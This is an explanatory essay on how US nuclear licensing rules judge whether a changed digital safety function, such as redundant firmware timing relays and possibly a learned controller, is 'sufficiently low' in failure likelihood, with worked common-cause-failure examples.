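# Judging that failure is "sufficiently low" in likelihood when safety software is changed, including learned controllers

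## What is being judged when safety software is changed?

Engineers who change the software or hardware behind a safety function have to judge whether the new version is unlikely enough to fail, and especially whether all its redundant copies could fail at once. Under United States nuclear regulation, engineers who judge the new version acceptable describe its likelihood of failure as "sufficiently low". They base this judgement on the design's attributes, the quality of the design process, and operating experience. Nuclear plants are a good starting point because federal rules require them to document the judgement.

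A hypothetical plant has two pumps for emergency cooling water, each with its own piping, power supply and controls, and one pump is enough. On each side, an analogue timing relay, a switch that closes after a set number of seconds, delays the pump's start until the emergency diesel generator has reached full speed. The relays are decades old and the maker no longer sells parts, so the operator replaces both with digital relays of the same model, running the same firmware (software held in the device's permanent memory).

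Replacing analogue relays, including timing relays, with digital ones is a routine job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, put it first in a list of changes that plants can likely make without its prior approval (NRC, 2018). But the plant has replaced two devices that aged separately with two copies of one program.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Starting the pump is a safety function, an action that a system must perform to prevent or limit an accident. Each pump, with its piping, power and controls, forms a train, and having two trains where one would do is redundancy. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with the utilities, wrote *Guideline on Licensing Digital Upgrades* (2002) for changes of this kind. Its definition of redundancy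 requires that any one of the alternatives can do the job whatever has happened to the others.

Redundancy protects against a single failure, which is the loss of one component, such as when a coil burns out or a contact sticks. Designers assume that a single failure will happen at a bad moment and show that the plant can withstand it. This assumption appears in the plant's safety analysis report, which is kept updated and describes the plant's design, the accidents and malfunctions its engineers analysed, and the results.

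In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several items that were meant to back each other up. The cause may lie in the design, the environment, or the way people run the plant. For example, a technician might set two redundant relays to the same wrong delay. NEI and EPRI add that failures in redundant equipment compromise safety if they are concurrent, meaning that they occur within an interval too short for anyone to plausibly have corrected them.

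Some invented figures show how much this matters. Let each relay fail on one demand in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. Now let one in ten of a relay's failures come from a cause that also disables its twin. Both then fail on roughly one demand in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. As a formula,

P(both fail) ≈ p² + βp

where p is the failure probability of one relay and β, which risk analysts call the beta-factor, is the share of failures that strike both. The second term swamps the first. A third identical relay would turn p² into p³ and leave βp where it was, so buying more copies soon stops helping.

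Hardware can also fail from a common cause, and plants have long operated with that risk. NEI and EPRI explain why designers placed such common-cause failures beyond the events that a plant's design has to cover. Manufacturers work to high standards, the trains are physically separated, and corrosion or premature wear develops slowly enough for maintenance staff to catch it before a safety function is lost.

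### Latent faults and triggers

Only the first of those reasons applies to software. Putting two copies of a program in separate rooms does not make their failures independent, and software does not wear out, so an inspector cannot look for gradual decline. A program fails when an input or condition, called a trigger, activates a defect already present in the design, called a latent fault.

Suppose the new relay's firmware counts milliseconds in a 32-bit register and freezes when the count overflows, which takes 49.7 days of continuous power. Both relays pass a week-long acceptance test, and a technician switches them on during the same afternoon. A check on day 30 finds nothing wrong, but about three weeks later both relays freeze within minutes of each other. Until the next check, on day 60, neither pump can be started automatically, although both pumps still work. Switching on the second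 relay a week after the first would have helped only if somebody had noticed the first relay's failure before the second one froze.

Most faults do less harm than this. EPRI's *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004) breaks the path from fault to failure into steps. The fault has to go undetected through development and checking. A condition the designers did not anticipate has to activate it. The activated fault then has to cause a real failure, but sometimes it causes only a clumsy but acceptable response, or something else overrides it first. A failure in one channel, the chain of electronics that carries a signal through to an action, becomes a common-cause failure only if the same condition reaches the identical channels at the same time. A second system also fails only if the condition reaches it, activates the same or a related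 fault there, and disables something that matters.

EPRI reasonably concludes that a software bug does not necessarily cause a failure. But within a single system, a bug that makes one channel fail is likely to make the redundant channels fail too. The channels monitor the same plant and respond to the same emergency, so they normally receive almost the same inputs at almost the same moment, and identical programs given identical inputs make the same errors. NEI and EPRI even suggest that a software common-cause failure could be classed as a special kind of single failure, because the same undetected design error is present in every channel.

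The error may be in the specification. According to NEI and EPRI, most problems with digital systems arise in specifying the system rather than in building it. If the specification for the relay omits a condition, such as a brief dip in supply voltage, both trains will have the same omission even if the program follows the specification perfectly.

However, digital hardware is usually more reliable than the equipment it replaces, and it can test itself and raise an alarm when something breaks. One programmable controller may replace many relays, and NEI and EPRI point out that fewer parts mean fewer chances of a common hardware failure. But most digital devices, counting their software, are much more complex than their predecessors, which leaves engineers less sure how likely a failure is. Some changes in behaviour involve no failure. In one of the handbook's examples, a new chart recorder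 takes ten samples a second and averages them, so it may miss brief spikes that the old one would have drawn.

### 10 CFR 50.59 in outline

The licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating licence, works out for itself whether it must ask the NRC before fitting the relays. The rule it applies is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 50.59. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a licensee may change the plant described in its safety analysis report without a licence amendment only if two things hold. The change must leave alone the technical specifications, which are operating limits and requirements written into the licence, and it must not meet any of a list of criteria. NEI and EPRI set out the eight criteria as questions. In plain words, would the change:

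1. raise the frequency of an accident more than minimally?
2. raise the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety more than minimally?
3. raise the radiological consequences of an accident more than minimally?
4. raise the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally?
5. make possible an accident of a type that the safety analysis report does not cover?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
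7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding?
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analyses?

One yes is enough. The licensee must then apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC's approval before it makes the change.

A screening step first removes changes that could not adversely affect any function the report describes. NEI and EPRI advise sending most digital upgrades of redundant safety systems on to the full set of questions, because software may slightly raise the likelihood of failure in each channel and therefore in all of them together. They allow a very simple device to be screened out, such as a pressure or flow transmitter with one input, one output, thorough testing and a long service record.

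For the two relays, questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 matter most because they depend on how likely the new devices are to fail. The NRC allows a single finding of "sufficiently low" likelihood to answer all four. Other properties can still lead to a yes. NEI and EPRI describe a digital protection system for a boiling-water reactor that is expected to be more reliable than the analogue one but responds more slowly than the safety analysis report allows. The slower response is enough to require the licensee to seek NRC approval.

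The eight questions in 50.59 determine whether the NRC must review a change before it goes ahead. The rule provides what the NRC calls "a threshold for regulatory review, not a determination of safety". Before applying it, the licensee is supposed to have settled whether the change is safe, through engineering evaluations under its quality assurance programme. Answering no to all eight questions does not show that the relays are safe, and the NRC may well approve the change even if an answer is yes.

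Regulatory duty does not always match risk under neighbouring rules either. EPRI gives the example of digital controllers in both trains of an essential service water system, which carries heat away from safety equipment. NRC guidance does not call for a formal study of common-cause failure there, because the system is outside the actuation logic that the guidance covers. But losing both trains could matter a great deal in several accident sequences, so the utility in the example does the study anyway.

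If every answer is no, nobody outside the company has to approve the argument before the device goes into service. NRC inspectors who later examined files of this kind found inconsistent engineering evaluations and gaps in the documentation of the written answers. The NRC's 2018 guidance was partly a response to those findings.

The rules around 50.59 may soon change. The NRC announced a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing on July 1, 2026, according to *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026). Power Magazine reports that the proposal would update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis, the family of rules that includes 50.59.

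### Probability of failure on demand

It would be convenient to answer the likelihood questions with a number. For a device that spends its life waiting, the natural one is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function fails when a randomly chosen real demand calls on it. For a program that always responds in the same way to the same conditions, this is

PFD = Σ P(x) · f(x)

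The sum runs over every set of conditions x in which a demand might arrive, including the program's internal state. P(x) is the probability that a demand arrives under those conditions, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails under them and 0 if it does not. The values of P(x) make up the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions in use. The program is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from which conditions occur.

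Suppose technicians restart both freezing relays every 60 days and a demand is equally likely at any time. Each relay is frozen for the last 10.3 days of the cycle, so its PFD is about 0.17. Both are frozen on the same days, so the PFD of the pair is also about 0.17 and the second relay does not lower it. Two independent relays with the same individual PFD would both fail on only about 3 per cent of demands.

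That calculation works only because the fault is known. Nobody has a list of the conditions under which f(x) equals 1 in a real program, and engineers who had one would fix the program. NEI and EPRI wrote in 2002 that methods existed for conservatively estimating the reliability of hardware, but they found no established consensus method for accurately quantifying that of software. They linked the greater uncertainty to the complexity that software adds. They told licensees to judge dependability qualitatively instead, or to assume a deliberately pessimistic value.

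The resulting arguments can look more numerical than they are. In one example from NEI and EPRI, a plant's risk assessment already includes a probability that a simple trip device fails from any cause. The licensee concedes that present methods cannot establish an accurate probability of software common-cause failure, but concludes from the program's review and service record that it would be much smaller than the existing figure, say, by a factor of ten. That factor is an engineer's judgment rather than a measurement, and its worth depends on the evidence behind it.

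Analysts can also avoid estimating the likelihood. The NRC guidance that EPRI discussed in 2004 takes this approach for major digital replacements of the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency equipment. Analysts assume that the common-cause failure happens, then show that the plant has a different means of coping with it. EPRI objected that this treats every such failure as either certain or impossible, and so gives no credit for design features that make it less likely. It agreed that there was no consensus method for calculating precise likelihoods, but argued that qualitative techniques could produce estimates good enough for comparing risks.

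The same judgement is needed for a learned controller. This is a component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or simulated experience and whose output acts on a physical system. One example is a network, trained in a plant simulator, that sets a feedwater valve from measured water level and steam flow. Each retraining produces a new version to judge.

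## What does "sufficiently low" mean in the rules?

The 2002 handbook by NEI and EPRI defines the likelihood of a failure caused by software as "sufficiently low" if it meets two conditions. The failure must be much less likely than the failures that the plant's safety analysis report considers, such as single failures. Its likelihood must also be comparable to that of common-cause failures that the report leaves out, such as design flaws, maintenance errors and calibration errors. The NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) and NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) use the same definition.

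The two timing relays show why both comparisons matter. In the earlier invented figures, each relay fails on one demand in 1,000, and shared causes stop both on about one in 10,000. If the new firmware contained a fault that stopped both relays on one demand in 100,000, that fault would be a hundred times less likely than the failure of a single relay and would easily pass the first comparison. But it would still be ten times as likely as two independent failures on the same demand, so passing the first comparison is weak evidence about the risk of losing both pumps.

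The second comparison deals with that risk. The firmware fault adds only about a tenth to the likelihood of the plant's existing common-cause failures. Engineers left those failures out of the safety analysis because they thought them rare enough, and for the same reason they can leave out a new one that is no more likely. But "comparable" is a loose word. It could also describe a firmware fault as likely as all the existing common causes combined, which would double the chance of losing both pumps.

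### Why "sufficiently low" is stricter than "not credible"

The NRC warns against treating "sufficiently low" as another way of saying "not credible", a term nuclear engineers also use to classify failures. A failure is credible if it is as likely as the malfunctions that the safety analysis report already assumes. A failure that is less likely than those malfunctions is not credible, but its likelihood is sufficiently low only if it is much less likely than they are. For example, suppose the report assumes that a single relay can fail, which happens on one demand in 1,000. A software fault that stops both relays on one demand in 3,000 is not credible by this test, but its likelihood is not sufficiently low.

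NEI and EPRI used both thresholds on the same page of their handbook. Under the looser one, a failure less likely than those in the report needs no further consideration. Under the NRC's 2018 guidance, the licensee must consider the effects of a potential failure unless its likelihood is sufficiently low, so the one-in-3,000 fault would need analysis.

The judgement has only two possible outcomes, sufficiently low or not. This suits the rule, because the licensee either applies for a licence amendment or doesn't. But engineers who think a failure is probably rare enough must record the same finding as engineers who are nearly certain, so a reader can judge how confident the engineers were only from the reasoning in the file.

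### How one finding answers four questions

The four questions about likelihood are criteria (i), (ii), (v) and (vi) of the rule, 10 CFR 50.59(c)(2). The NRC's single threshold is strict enough to satisfy all four.

Criteria (i) and (ii) concern increases in something the report already covers. Suppose existing equipment failures would cause a loss of feedwater, the water that feeds the steam generators, once every 50 years, and a software fault would add another every 5,000 years. The software fault would raise the frequency of the accident by 1 per cent. NEI and EPRI took "more than a minimal increase" in accident frequency to mean more than 10 per cent.

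Criteria (v) and (vi) concern the possibility of new accidents and malfunctions. Almost any device could fail in some new way, so NEI 96-07, NEI's general manual on 50.59, counts only accidents and malfunctions that are as likely as those in the safety analysis report. A failure that is much less likely does not count.

| Criterion | Why a "sufficiently low" finding answers it | What the licensee must analyse otherwise |
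|---|---|---|
| (i) More frequent accidents | A very rare equipment failure hardly raises the frequency of the accident it starts | How much the frequency rises, taking account of any related gains in reliability |
| (ii) More likely malfunctions | A very rare failure hardly raises the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions | How much the likelihood rises, and whether redundancy and independence survive |
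| (v) A different type of accident | Only accidents as likely as those in the report count | Whether the accident needs a new analysis or only a revision of an existing one |
| (vi) A malfunction with a different result | Only malfunctions as likely as those in the report count | Whether the result stays within those the report has evaluated |

If the finding is "not sufficiently low", the answers to the four questions may still be no. The licensee has to do the analysis in the last column, where NEI allows it to count some benefits of the change. For example, a new controller might introduce a possible software fault but also replace circuit boards that often broke down. The licensee may weigh these effects together because they are interdependent. It must evaluate unrelated effects separately, so it could not use better hardware in one system to offset a software fault in another.

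A licensee may also find that existing equipment and procedures provide an adequate backup, with at most minor changes to the procedures. NEI and EPRI wrote that the change then creates no new outcome. They were wary of adding a new backup just to pass the test, because extra equipment adds complexity and more chances for maintenance errors.

In one of NEI's examples, a licensee has to apply for the NRC's approval because its engineers conclude that the likelihood of a software failure is not sufficiently low. The plant gives new digital controls with identical software to the two chillers that cool its main control room. That room houses the electronics that start the emergency injection pumps. A software failure could disable both chillers and then both injection pumps, so the licensee can no longer assume, as its safety analysis does, that only one chiller control system fails.

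Two other examples from NEI are less helpful. In both, a plant replaces the controls of its two main feedwater pumps with identical digital systems, but the likelihood of failure is sufficiently low in only one of them. NEI says weak design attributes made the difference, but refers readers to an imaginary "design change package X" for the details. The examples show what a licensee does with each finding, but not how the engineers reached it.

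### Which changes the 2018 guidance covers

The NRC wrote its 2018 guidance, formally Supplement 1 to Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, mainly for modest changes to safety-related equipment. Besides relays, its list of changes that plants can likely make without prior approval includes:

- controls for chillers and lubricating-oil coolers that support safety equipment
- controls for systems that support the emergency diesel generators, such as voltage regulation
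- circuit breakers with digital devices inside them
- digital recorders and indicators
- digital upgrades to control systems that are not safety-related.

The NRC expects the evaluation to be straightforward if the change neither connects separate channels or systems nor weakens their redundancy, diversity, separation or independence. Two relays in separate cabinets meet that condition. If the plant put both relays on one network, or moved both timing functions into a single controller, the engineers would have to show that a fault could not spread from one train to the other.

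The NRC did not direct the guidance at replacements of the reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor, or the engineered safety features actuation system, which starts emergency equipment, or at changes to the internal logic of these systems. That logic includes the voting logic that checks whether enough channels agree to act, the switches that trip when a signal crosses a limit, and the electronics that process the signals. NEI goes further and tells licensees not to use a qualitative assessment, the documented argument behind a "sufficiently low" finding, for any of these replacements or changes.

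The NRC says only that such changes would likely involve "additional considerations". The main one is that a shared fault in the actuation system could disable several protections at once. A timing relay starts one pump, but the actuation system sends commands to many pieces of emergency equipment in many kinds of accident. For these systems, analysts instead assume that the common-cause failure happens and show that the plant can cope with it.

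NRC reviewers judge that analysis under Branch Technical Position 7-19, a chapter of their review guidance. The underlying policy, from 1993, required a diverse means of coping with the failure, however unlikely it was.

In 2023 the NRC's Commission relaxed this policy in memorandum SRM-SECY-22-0076. Applicants may now use risk information to judge how much a postulated common-cause failure matters. They may also rely on measures other than diversity if they show that those measures are adequate. The NRC staff revised Branch Technical Position 7-19 to match in 2024. The new policy partly addresses EPRI's 2004 complaint about the lack of credit for preventive design features. The assessment must still start from the failure and its effects, whereas a "sufficiently low" finding for the relays lets the licensee leave those effects out of its 50.59 evaluation.

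### The dispute over "a different result"

NEI and EPRI's handbook mixed engineering advice with licensing advice, and the NRC asked NEI to separate the two. NEI put the licensing advice for digital changes into a new Appendix D to its manual, NEI 96-07. The NRC staff made 85 comments on a July 2018 version. They resolved most of them, but a disagreement about criterion (vi), which covers malfunctions with a different result, lasted until 2020.

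The staff objected that NEI was comparing results only with the section of the safety analysis report that holds the safety analyses. Philip McKenna, an NRC branch chief, told the agency's outside technical advisers how the two sides settled this (transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control*, 2020). In June 2019 NEI and the staff worked through seven examples together and reached basically the same answers on all but one. NEI explained that it had meant any safety analysis anywhere in the report. The staff realised that their own draft wording could make licensees apply for approval they didn't need.

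McKenna used feedwater valves to show how the agreed test works. A plant's report assumes that one of four feedwater control valves fails open. After a digital upgrade, a shared fault could open all four. Under earlier guidance, licensees were to compare results at the level at which the report had evaluated the malfunction, such as the component or the system. On that comparison, four open valves look like a different result from one.

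Under the new test, the licensee may compare the outcome with an acceptance criterion, a limit that the safety analysis has to meet. In McKenna's example, the limit concerned departure from nucleate boiling, the point at which a film of steam covers the fuel rods and stops water from cooling them properly. If the plant stays within that limit with all four valves open, the result does not count as different.

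A draft of the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2020), Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 1.187, divides the test into two parts. A licensee must seek approval if the change fails either one:

- **Basic assumptions.** The change fails if it invalidates an assumption behind the existing evaluation. Examples are the single-failure assumption, redundancy and diversity.
- **Existing safety analysis.** The change fails if the existing analysis no longer covers the worst case, for instance because the plant would exceed an acceptance criterion.

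For the cooling-pump relays, the first part would probably decide the matter. If the likelihood of a common-cause failure that stops both trains is not sufficiently low, the plant can no longer assume that it will lose only one train, and the acceptance criteria make no difference.

Eric Benner, an NRC division director, told the advisers that the agency had "changed from past precedent on what is allowed". He acknowledged that some people thought the new position was inconsistent with the rule, but said the staff had worked closely with the agency's lawyers to make sure it was consistent.

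The critics' objection to the wording is reasonable, because opening four valves affects the plant more than opening one, even if the fuel stays cool in both cases. The staff's reading is closer to what matters for public safety, but it lets a licensee accept a more severe malfunction without the NRC's review, based on the licensee's own calculation. The licensee must still use analysis methods that the NRC has approved and take the acceptance criteria from its own safety analysis report or licensing basis.

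In the same draft, the NRC lets licensees use either the 2002 handbook or Appendix D, but not a mix of the two. Licensees who choose Appendix D still use the 2018 supplement to justify a "sufficiently low" finding, so the dispute over criterion (vi) did not change the definition.

### The move towards calculated risk in 2026

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an alternative way of evaluating changes for some new plants. These plants' licences rest more heavily on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often accident sequences would occur and how much harm they would do. According to PRIA's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026), a summary of the official notice, the criteria in 50.59 may not readily apply to these plants. A licensee that uses the alternative must request exemptions from the existing rules.

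The guide has little bearing on the relays. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1439* explains that the agency developed the guide as part of its preparation for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. Operators of today's American plants still follow 50.59.

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 could affect those operators. The NRC (2026) promised licensees new opportunities to use risk-informed approaches as alternatives to traditional requirements, including for safety analyses. For 50.59, such an approach would let a licensee use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase. The public had until August 31, 2026, to comment. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, warned that the NRC must keep enough guardrails while it makes licensing more efficient. The present criteria stay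 in force unless the NRC adopts a final rule that changes them.

In 2002, NEI and EPRI already let licensees use risk calculations for accident frequency under 50.59. Using them more widely would work well for a new pump or valve whose failure rate engineers know from maintenance records. For software, the analyst would still have to enter a probability that all copies fail together, and NEI and EPRI found no accepted method for determining it.

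### How well does the definition hold up?

"Much lower" could mean ten times lower or a thousand times lower, so two careful engineers could read the definition correctly and still disagree. Specifying a number would settle this only if the engineers also knew the rates they were comparing. NEI says numerical values for the likelihood of a malfunction are typically unavailable.

This weakens the second comparison more than the first, although the second matters more for redundant equipment. Single relays fail often enough for a plant, or several plants together, to collect some data. Design flaws and calibration errors that disable both trains are much rarer, so there is less data on them. NEI and EPRI also conceded that showing a software common-cause failure to be as unlikely as a hardware one is typically difficult, even when the developer has followed the full nuclear quality assurance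 process.

Uncertainty can work in the licensee's favour under NEI 96-07, because a change has a negligible effect if the uncertainties are so large that nobody can reasonably conclude that the likelihood has changed. A licensee who knows very little about new software could therefore seem to qualify. Under the guidance on digital changes, however, the licensee needs reasonable assurance that a software failure is unlikely, and a lack of evidence doesn't provide it. This safeguard depends on the company's own reviewers being able to tell good evidence from a lack of reported problems.

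The most serious difficulty concerns design errors. NEI and EPRI wrote that safety analysis reports do not evaluate failures due to design errors, and that licensees need not treat them as potential malfunctions because control of the design process minimises them. But a software common-cause failure is a design error, or at least begins with one, so taken literally, the sentence would exclude the failures that the definition is meant to judge. NEI and EPRI clearly did not intend this, because in the same part of the handbook they tell licensees to evaluate software quality and decide whether failure is sufficiently unlikely.

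Even on the more sensible reading, the argument is circular. Design flaws are among the failures whose likelihood the new software has to match. Engineers assume that those flaws are rare because good processes prevent them, then cite a good process as evidence that the software is equally safe. NEI and EPRI also say that a common-cause software failure in a high-quality digital system is significantly less likely than a single hardware failure, while admitting that the likelihood is "not quantifiable". This may well be true, but an engineer who starts from it has already assumed the answer to the first comparison and only has to show that the system is of high quality.

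A defender of the definition can reply that a relative threshold suits the purpose of 50.59. The NRC licensed the plant based on an analysis that covered some failures and left out others. If a change adds only failures as rare as those left out, the plant is still essentially the one the NRC reviewed, and the NRC has little reason to review it again. A fixed number would not show whether the plant is still essentially the same, since it might be stricter than the original analysis at one plant and looser at another.

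The reply is convincing for a rule about who must review a change. But "sufficiently low" loses much of its meaning without a safety analysis report to compare against. Engineers who use a neural network to control a feedwater valve at a licensed plant would have such a report. In an industry without these reports, engineers would first have to write down which failures the system must withstand and which they are prepared to leave out.

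Even at a nuclear plant, the finding affects what must be analyzed as well as who reviews the change. Once the licensee finds the likelihood sufficiently low, its 50.59 evaluation need not consider what would happen if both relays failed together. If the finding is wrong, the plant may have no analysis of that failure beyond whatever its engineers did during design.

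## How do engineers reach and document the judgement?

Engineers reach a "sufficiently low" finding by writing a qualitative assessment. NEI and EPRI's 2002 handbook described what evidence to gather. But licensees who followed it produced documentation of uneven quality, and in 2018 the NRC issued its supplement to explain the method more fully.

### Why the NRC wrote the supplement

The problems went back years. In May 2010, the NRC issued an information notice entitled "Implementation of a Digital Control System Under 10 CFR 50.59" (*Information Notices*, 2010). In November 2013, NRC staff sent NEI a sample of their concerns about the handbook. In a later draft of the supplement, the NRC wrote that inspections had shown that some licensees had difficulty with the technical guidance and its acceptance criteria.

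The industry also presented its complaints at a public meeting in July 2014. In *Concerns 4 & 8 from NRC Nov. 5, 2013 letter to NEI*, Austgen and Ramendick (2014), speaking for an NEI team working on the handbook, listed the obstacles to digital technology, including a 50.59 inspection finding on the solid-state protection system at the Harris plant in North Carolina. They argued that such obstacles put plants at a substantial disadvantage in managing ageing equipment.

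NEI later accepted much of the inspectors' criticism. Lane (2023), in *Request for Review and Endorsement of NEI 23-03*, sent the NRC new guidance for research and test reactors. In that guidance, NEI acknowledged that use of the handbook "has not been consistent or thorough across the industry". The guidance keeps the same three factors.

The NRC wanted better documentation and less uncertainty for licensees who make digital changes without its prior approval. According to NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, the industry wanted to make such changes without undue regulatory burden. NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* announced workshops for plant engineers on the supplement, with NRC inspectors taking part.

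### The three factors

The NRC has engineers assess three factors separately and then weigh them together. It gives examples of evidence for each factor, but an assessment need not cover every example. The last column below shows evidence a licensee might offer for the two timing relays.

| Factor | Some of the NRC's examples | Possible evidence for the relays |
|---|---|---|
| Design attributes | Diversity and independence; watchdog timers that work independently of the software; self-testing; triggers that do not strike all copies at once; simplicity; testability | A separate circuit raises an alarm if the firmware stops counting |
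| Process quality | Recognised standards; a supplier with a nuclear quality assurance programme; tests for earthquakes and electrical interference; extensive checks of custom code | The maker's development and test records, which the licensee has examined |
| Operating experience | Service in similar applications, environments and duty cycles; similar hardware and software; a design that takes account of past failures | Several years' service of the same firmware in other standby pumps |

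The engineers have to describe the failures that the change could introduce and explain how a specific feature deals with each one, not just list good features. A watchdog timer, for example, reacts when a regular signal from the program stops. It could detect the relays' freezing fault even if nobody knew about the 32-bit counter, but it would miss a relay that kept running with the wrong delay.

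The NRC's *Qualitative Assessment Framework* (2017), an early draft of the method, uses a weld to explain why engineers need evidence of both design and process. The metal surfaces must be clean before the welder starts, but an inspector generally cannot tell from the finished weld whether they were. So the plant trains the welder in cleaning and has somebody inspect the surfaces during the job. Similarly, engineers may be unable to tell from a finished program whether its developers skipped a review.

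In the final supplement, design attributes and process quality are essential to every assessment. Operating experience can usually make up for weakness in either. Simplicity and high testability can also help make up for a device's short service record, provided that engineers test the device thoroughly and account for any untested states.

These rules seem to conflict, because a service record can offset weakness in factors that are always essential. The sensible reading is that engineers must present some evidence about both design and process, and may then use a good record to strengthen a weak case. NEI and EPRI likewise warned against using operating history as the only method of evaluation.

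In one example, a licensee assessed new speed governors for its emergency diesel generators. The maker had developed the governors' software for the commercial market, so the licensee relied on commercial-grade dedication, a process for establishing that an ordinary product is good enough for nuclear safety use. It examined how the maker had developed the software, how complex the program was, and the product's service history. All the redundant generators would run the same software, but each also had a mechanical governor that could take over. If that failed as well, operators might still correct the problem. The licensee concluded that a software common-cause failure was not a significant concern.

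The mechanical governor makes a software failure less likely to stop the generator, but it doesn't make the software less likely to fail. In the 2017 draft, the NRC put coping measures like this into a fourth category, defence in depth, but the final supplement lists defence in depth among the design attributes. Engineers need to say whether they are judging the failure of the software or the loss of the safety function, because a backup is evidence only about the loss of the function.

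The NRC also doesn't specify how to weigh the factors against each other, so the engineers must decide how many years of service offset a gap in the development records. Some evidence belongs under more than one factor, and counting it twice makes the assessment look stronger than it is. For instance, the NRC lets licensees mention a supplier's continual process improvement under operating experience, although it is also evidence of process quality.

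### The six-step failure analysis

To judge how likely failures are, engineers first need to know which failures the change could cause. The NRC offers licensees an optional six-step table for this analysis.

1. The engineers describe the boundaries of the change and its connections to other equipment. They list the functions that it adds, removes or combines, and any actions that it transfers between operators and automatic controls.
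2. They compare the ways in which the old and new equipment can fail and describe the effects of any differences. They look for causes and triggers that the new equipment shares with other systems, and explain how they have resolved each potential failure.
3. Using the three factors, they decide whether the new equipment is at least as reliable as the old.
4. If it is, or if they find its dependability acceptable, they record their reasons and go on. Otherwise they consider changing the design or relying on existing backups.
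5. They summarise the results and cite the supporting documents, such as the standards they applied, hazard analyses and service records.
6. They use the conclusions to answer the 50.59 questions.

Step 2 could be endless for a device that runs thousands of lines of code, so NEI and EPRI suggest starting from the device's function. In one of their examples, a digital device replaces an analogue one whose only safety output is a relay contact that opens to trip a system. Whatever goes wrong inside the device, the contact can only open when it shouldn't, stay closed when it should open, or chatter between open and closed. The old device could fail in the same ways, so the new one's failures have no new effect on the system. Engineers must still ask whether these failures have become more likely and, if there are several copies of the device, whether they could all fail together.

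Step 3 is poorly suited to that last question. Suppose, as before, that each old timing relay fails on one demand in 1,000 and the two fail together on about one in 10,000. Each new relay fails on one demand in 5,000, but the two always fail together. The new pair therefore fails twice as often as the old pair, even though each new relay is five times as reliable as the one it replaces.

The NRC's draft listed two claims that engineers might make at this point. One compared the new device with the old, and the other compared the new device's common-cause failures with those that the safety analysis covers and those it does not. The final table keeps only the first comparison. Engineers who follow the table still have to make the second, because the definition of "sufficiently low" requires it.

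### Shared resources, networks and combined functions

The NRC tells licensees to take particular care with changes that connect equipment through shared resources, such as power supplies, controllers, two-way data links, and screens from which operators control several systems. If one of these fails, it may disable functions that used to fail separately. It may also make equipment operate incorrectly without failing, for example by starting a pump at the wrong time.

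In one of NEI and EPRI's examples, a plant replaces the analogue electronics that process its instrument signals with digital processors that communicate over a data network. The processors serve both the system that shuts down the reactor and the system that starts emergency equipment. The engineers find that garbled messages could slow the processors by giving them extra communication work, and both protective systems might then respond late. The plant's safety analysis had not covered this, so the licensee has to apply for a licence amendment.

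The NRC also accepts that combining functions can make a system more dependable by reducing complexity. But if the change reduces the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence of equipment important to safety, the licensee needs prior approval, however reliable the new device is.

The NRC also advises looking for common causes of failure in development and configuration tools, because a faulty tool could put the same error into both timing relays.

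### The emergency load sequencer

NEI and EPRI give two linked examples about replacing a plant's emergency load sequencers. After a loss of normal power, an emergency diesel generator cannot take on every pump and fan at once. When the sequencer detects a voltage drop in the electrical distribution system, it disconnects equipment so that the generator can reach its rated speed and voltage. It then reconnects the equipment in stages, following signals from the engineered safety features actuation system. If the sequencer fails, the emergency equipment that depends on it won't start automatically.

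The licensee replaces the obsolete sequencer in each of the two trains with a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, and has to consider whether a software fault could stop both.

The design evidence starts with the simplicity of the plant-specific program, which does little more than reproduce several time delays and some simple logic from the old system. Redundant components allow the controller to tolerate hardware faults, and self-diagnostics raise an alarm if hardware fails or normal processing stops. The engineers also analysed possible failures and changed the design to reduce the consequences of some.

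The NRC had already reviewed the controller as a general platform, including its hardware and how its built-in software was developed, and found it acceptable for safety-related use. The licensee dealt with the plant-specific actions the NRC had identified and developed the plant's own software under a nuclear quality assurance programme, using tools intended to reduce configuration errors. Engineers tested the complete sequencer against all its requirements and under abnormal conditions, and saw no unexpected behaviour.

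NEI and EPRI cite no service record for the sequencer in either example. Under the 2018 rules, the sequencer's simplicity and thorough testing would have to make up for the lack of a record.

The licensee concludes that a software common-cause failure is much less likely than the malfunctions in the safety analysis report. It answers no to the question of whether the change makes malfunctions more likely, and adds that the new equipment removes many of the old equipment's hardware weaknesses. It also answers no to the question of whether the change could cause a malfunction with a different result, because it judges the software failure too unlikely to consider.

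The judgement is based mainly on process quality, especially the NRC's review of the platform. The crucial inference is from "developed by accepted methods" to "much less likely than a single failure", and nothing in the examples measures the connection between the two. The inference may be reasonable for a program this simple, but the examples contain little that would persuade someone who doubted it.

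The NRC's review is also weakest where this plant differs from others, because it covers the general platform and not the plant-specific delays and logic. A wrong delay in the licensee's specification would escape both that review and any test against the specification. Sequencers have had software faults in service, including at Turkey Point in Florida.

The conclusion is incomplete as well, because the licensee never compares the software failure with the common-cause failures that the safety analysis leaves out.

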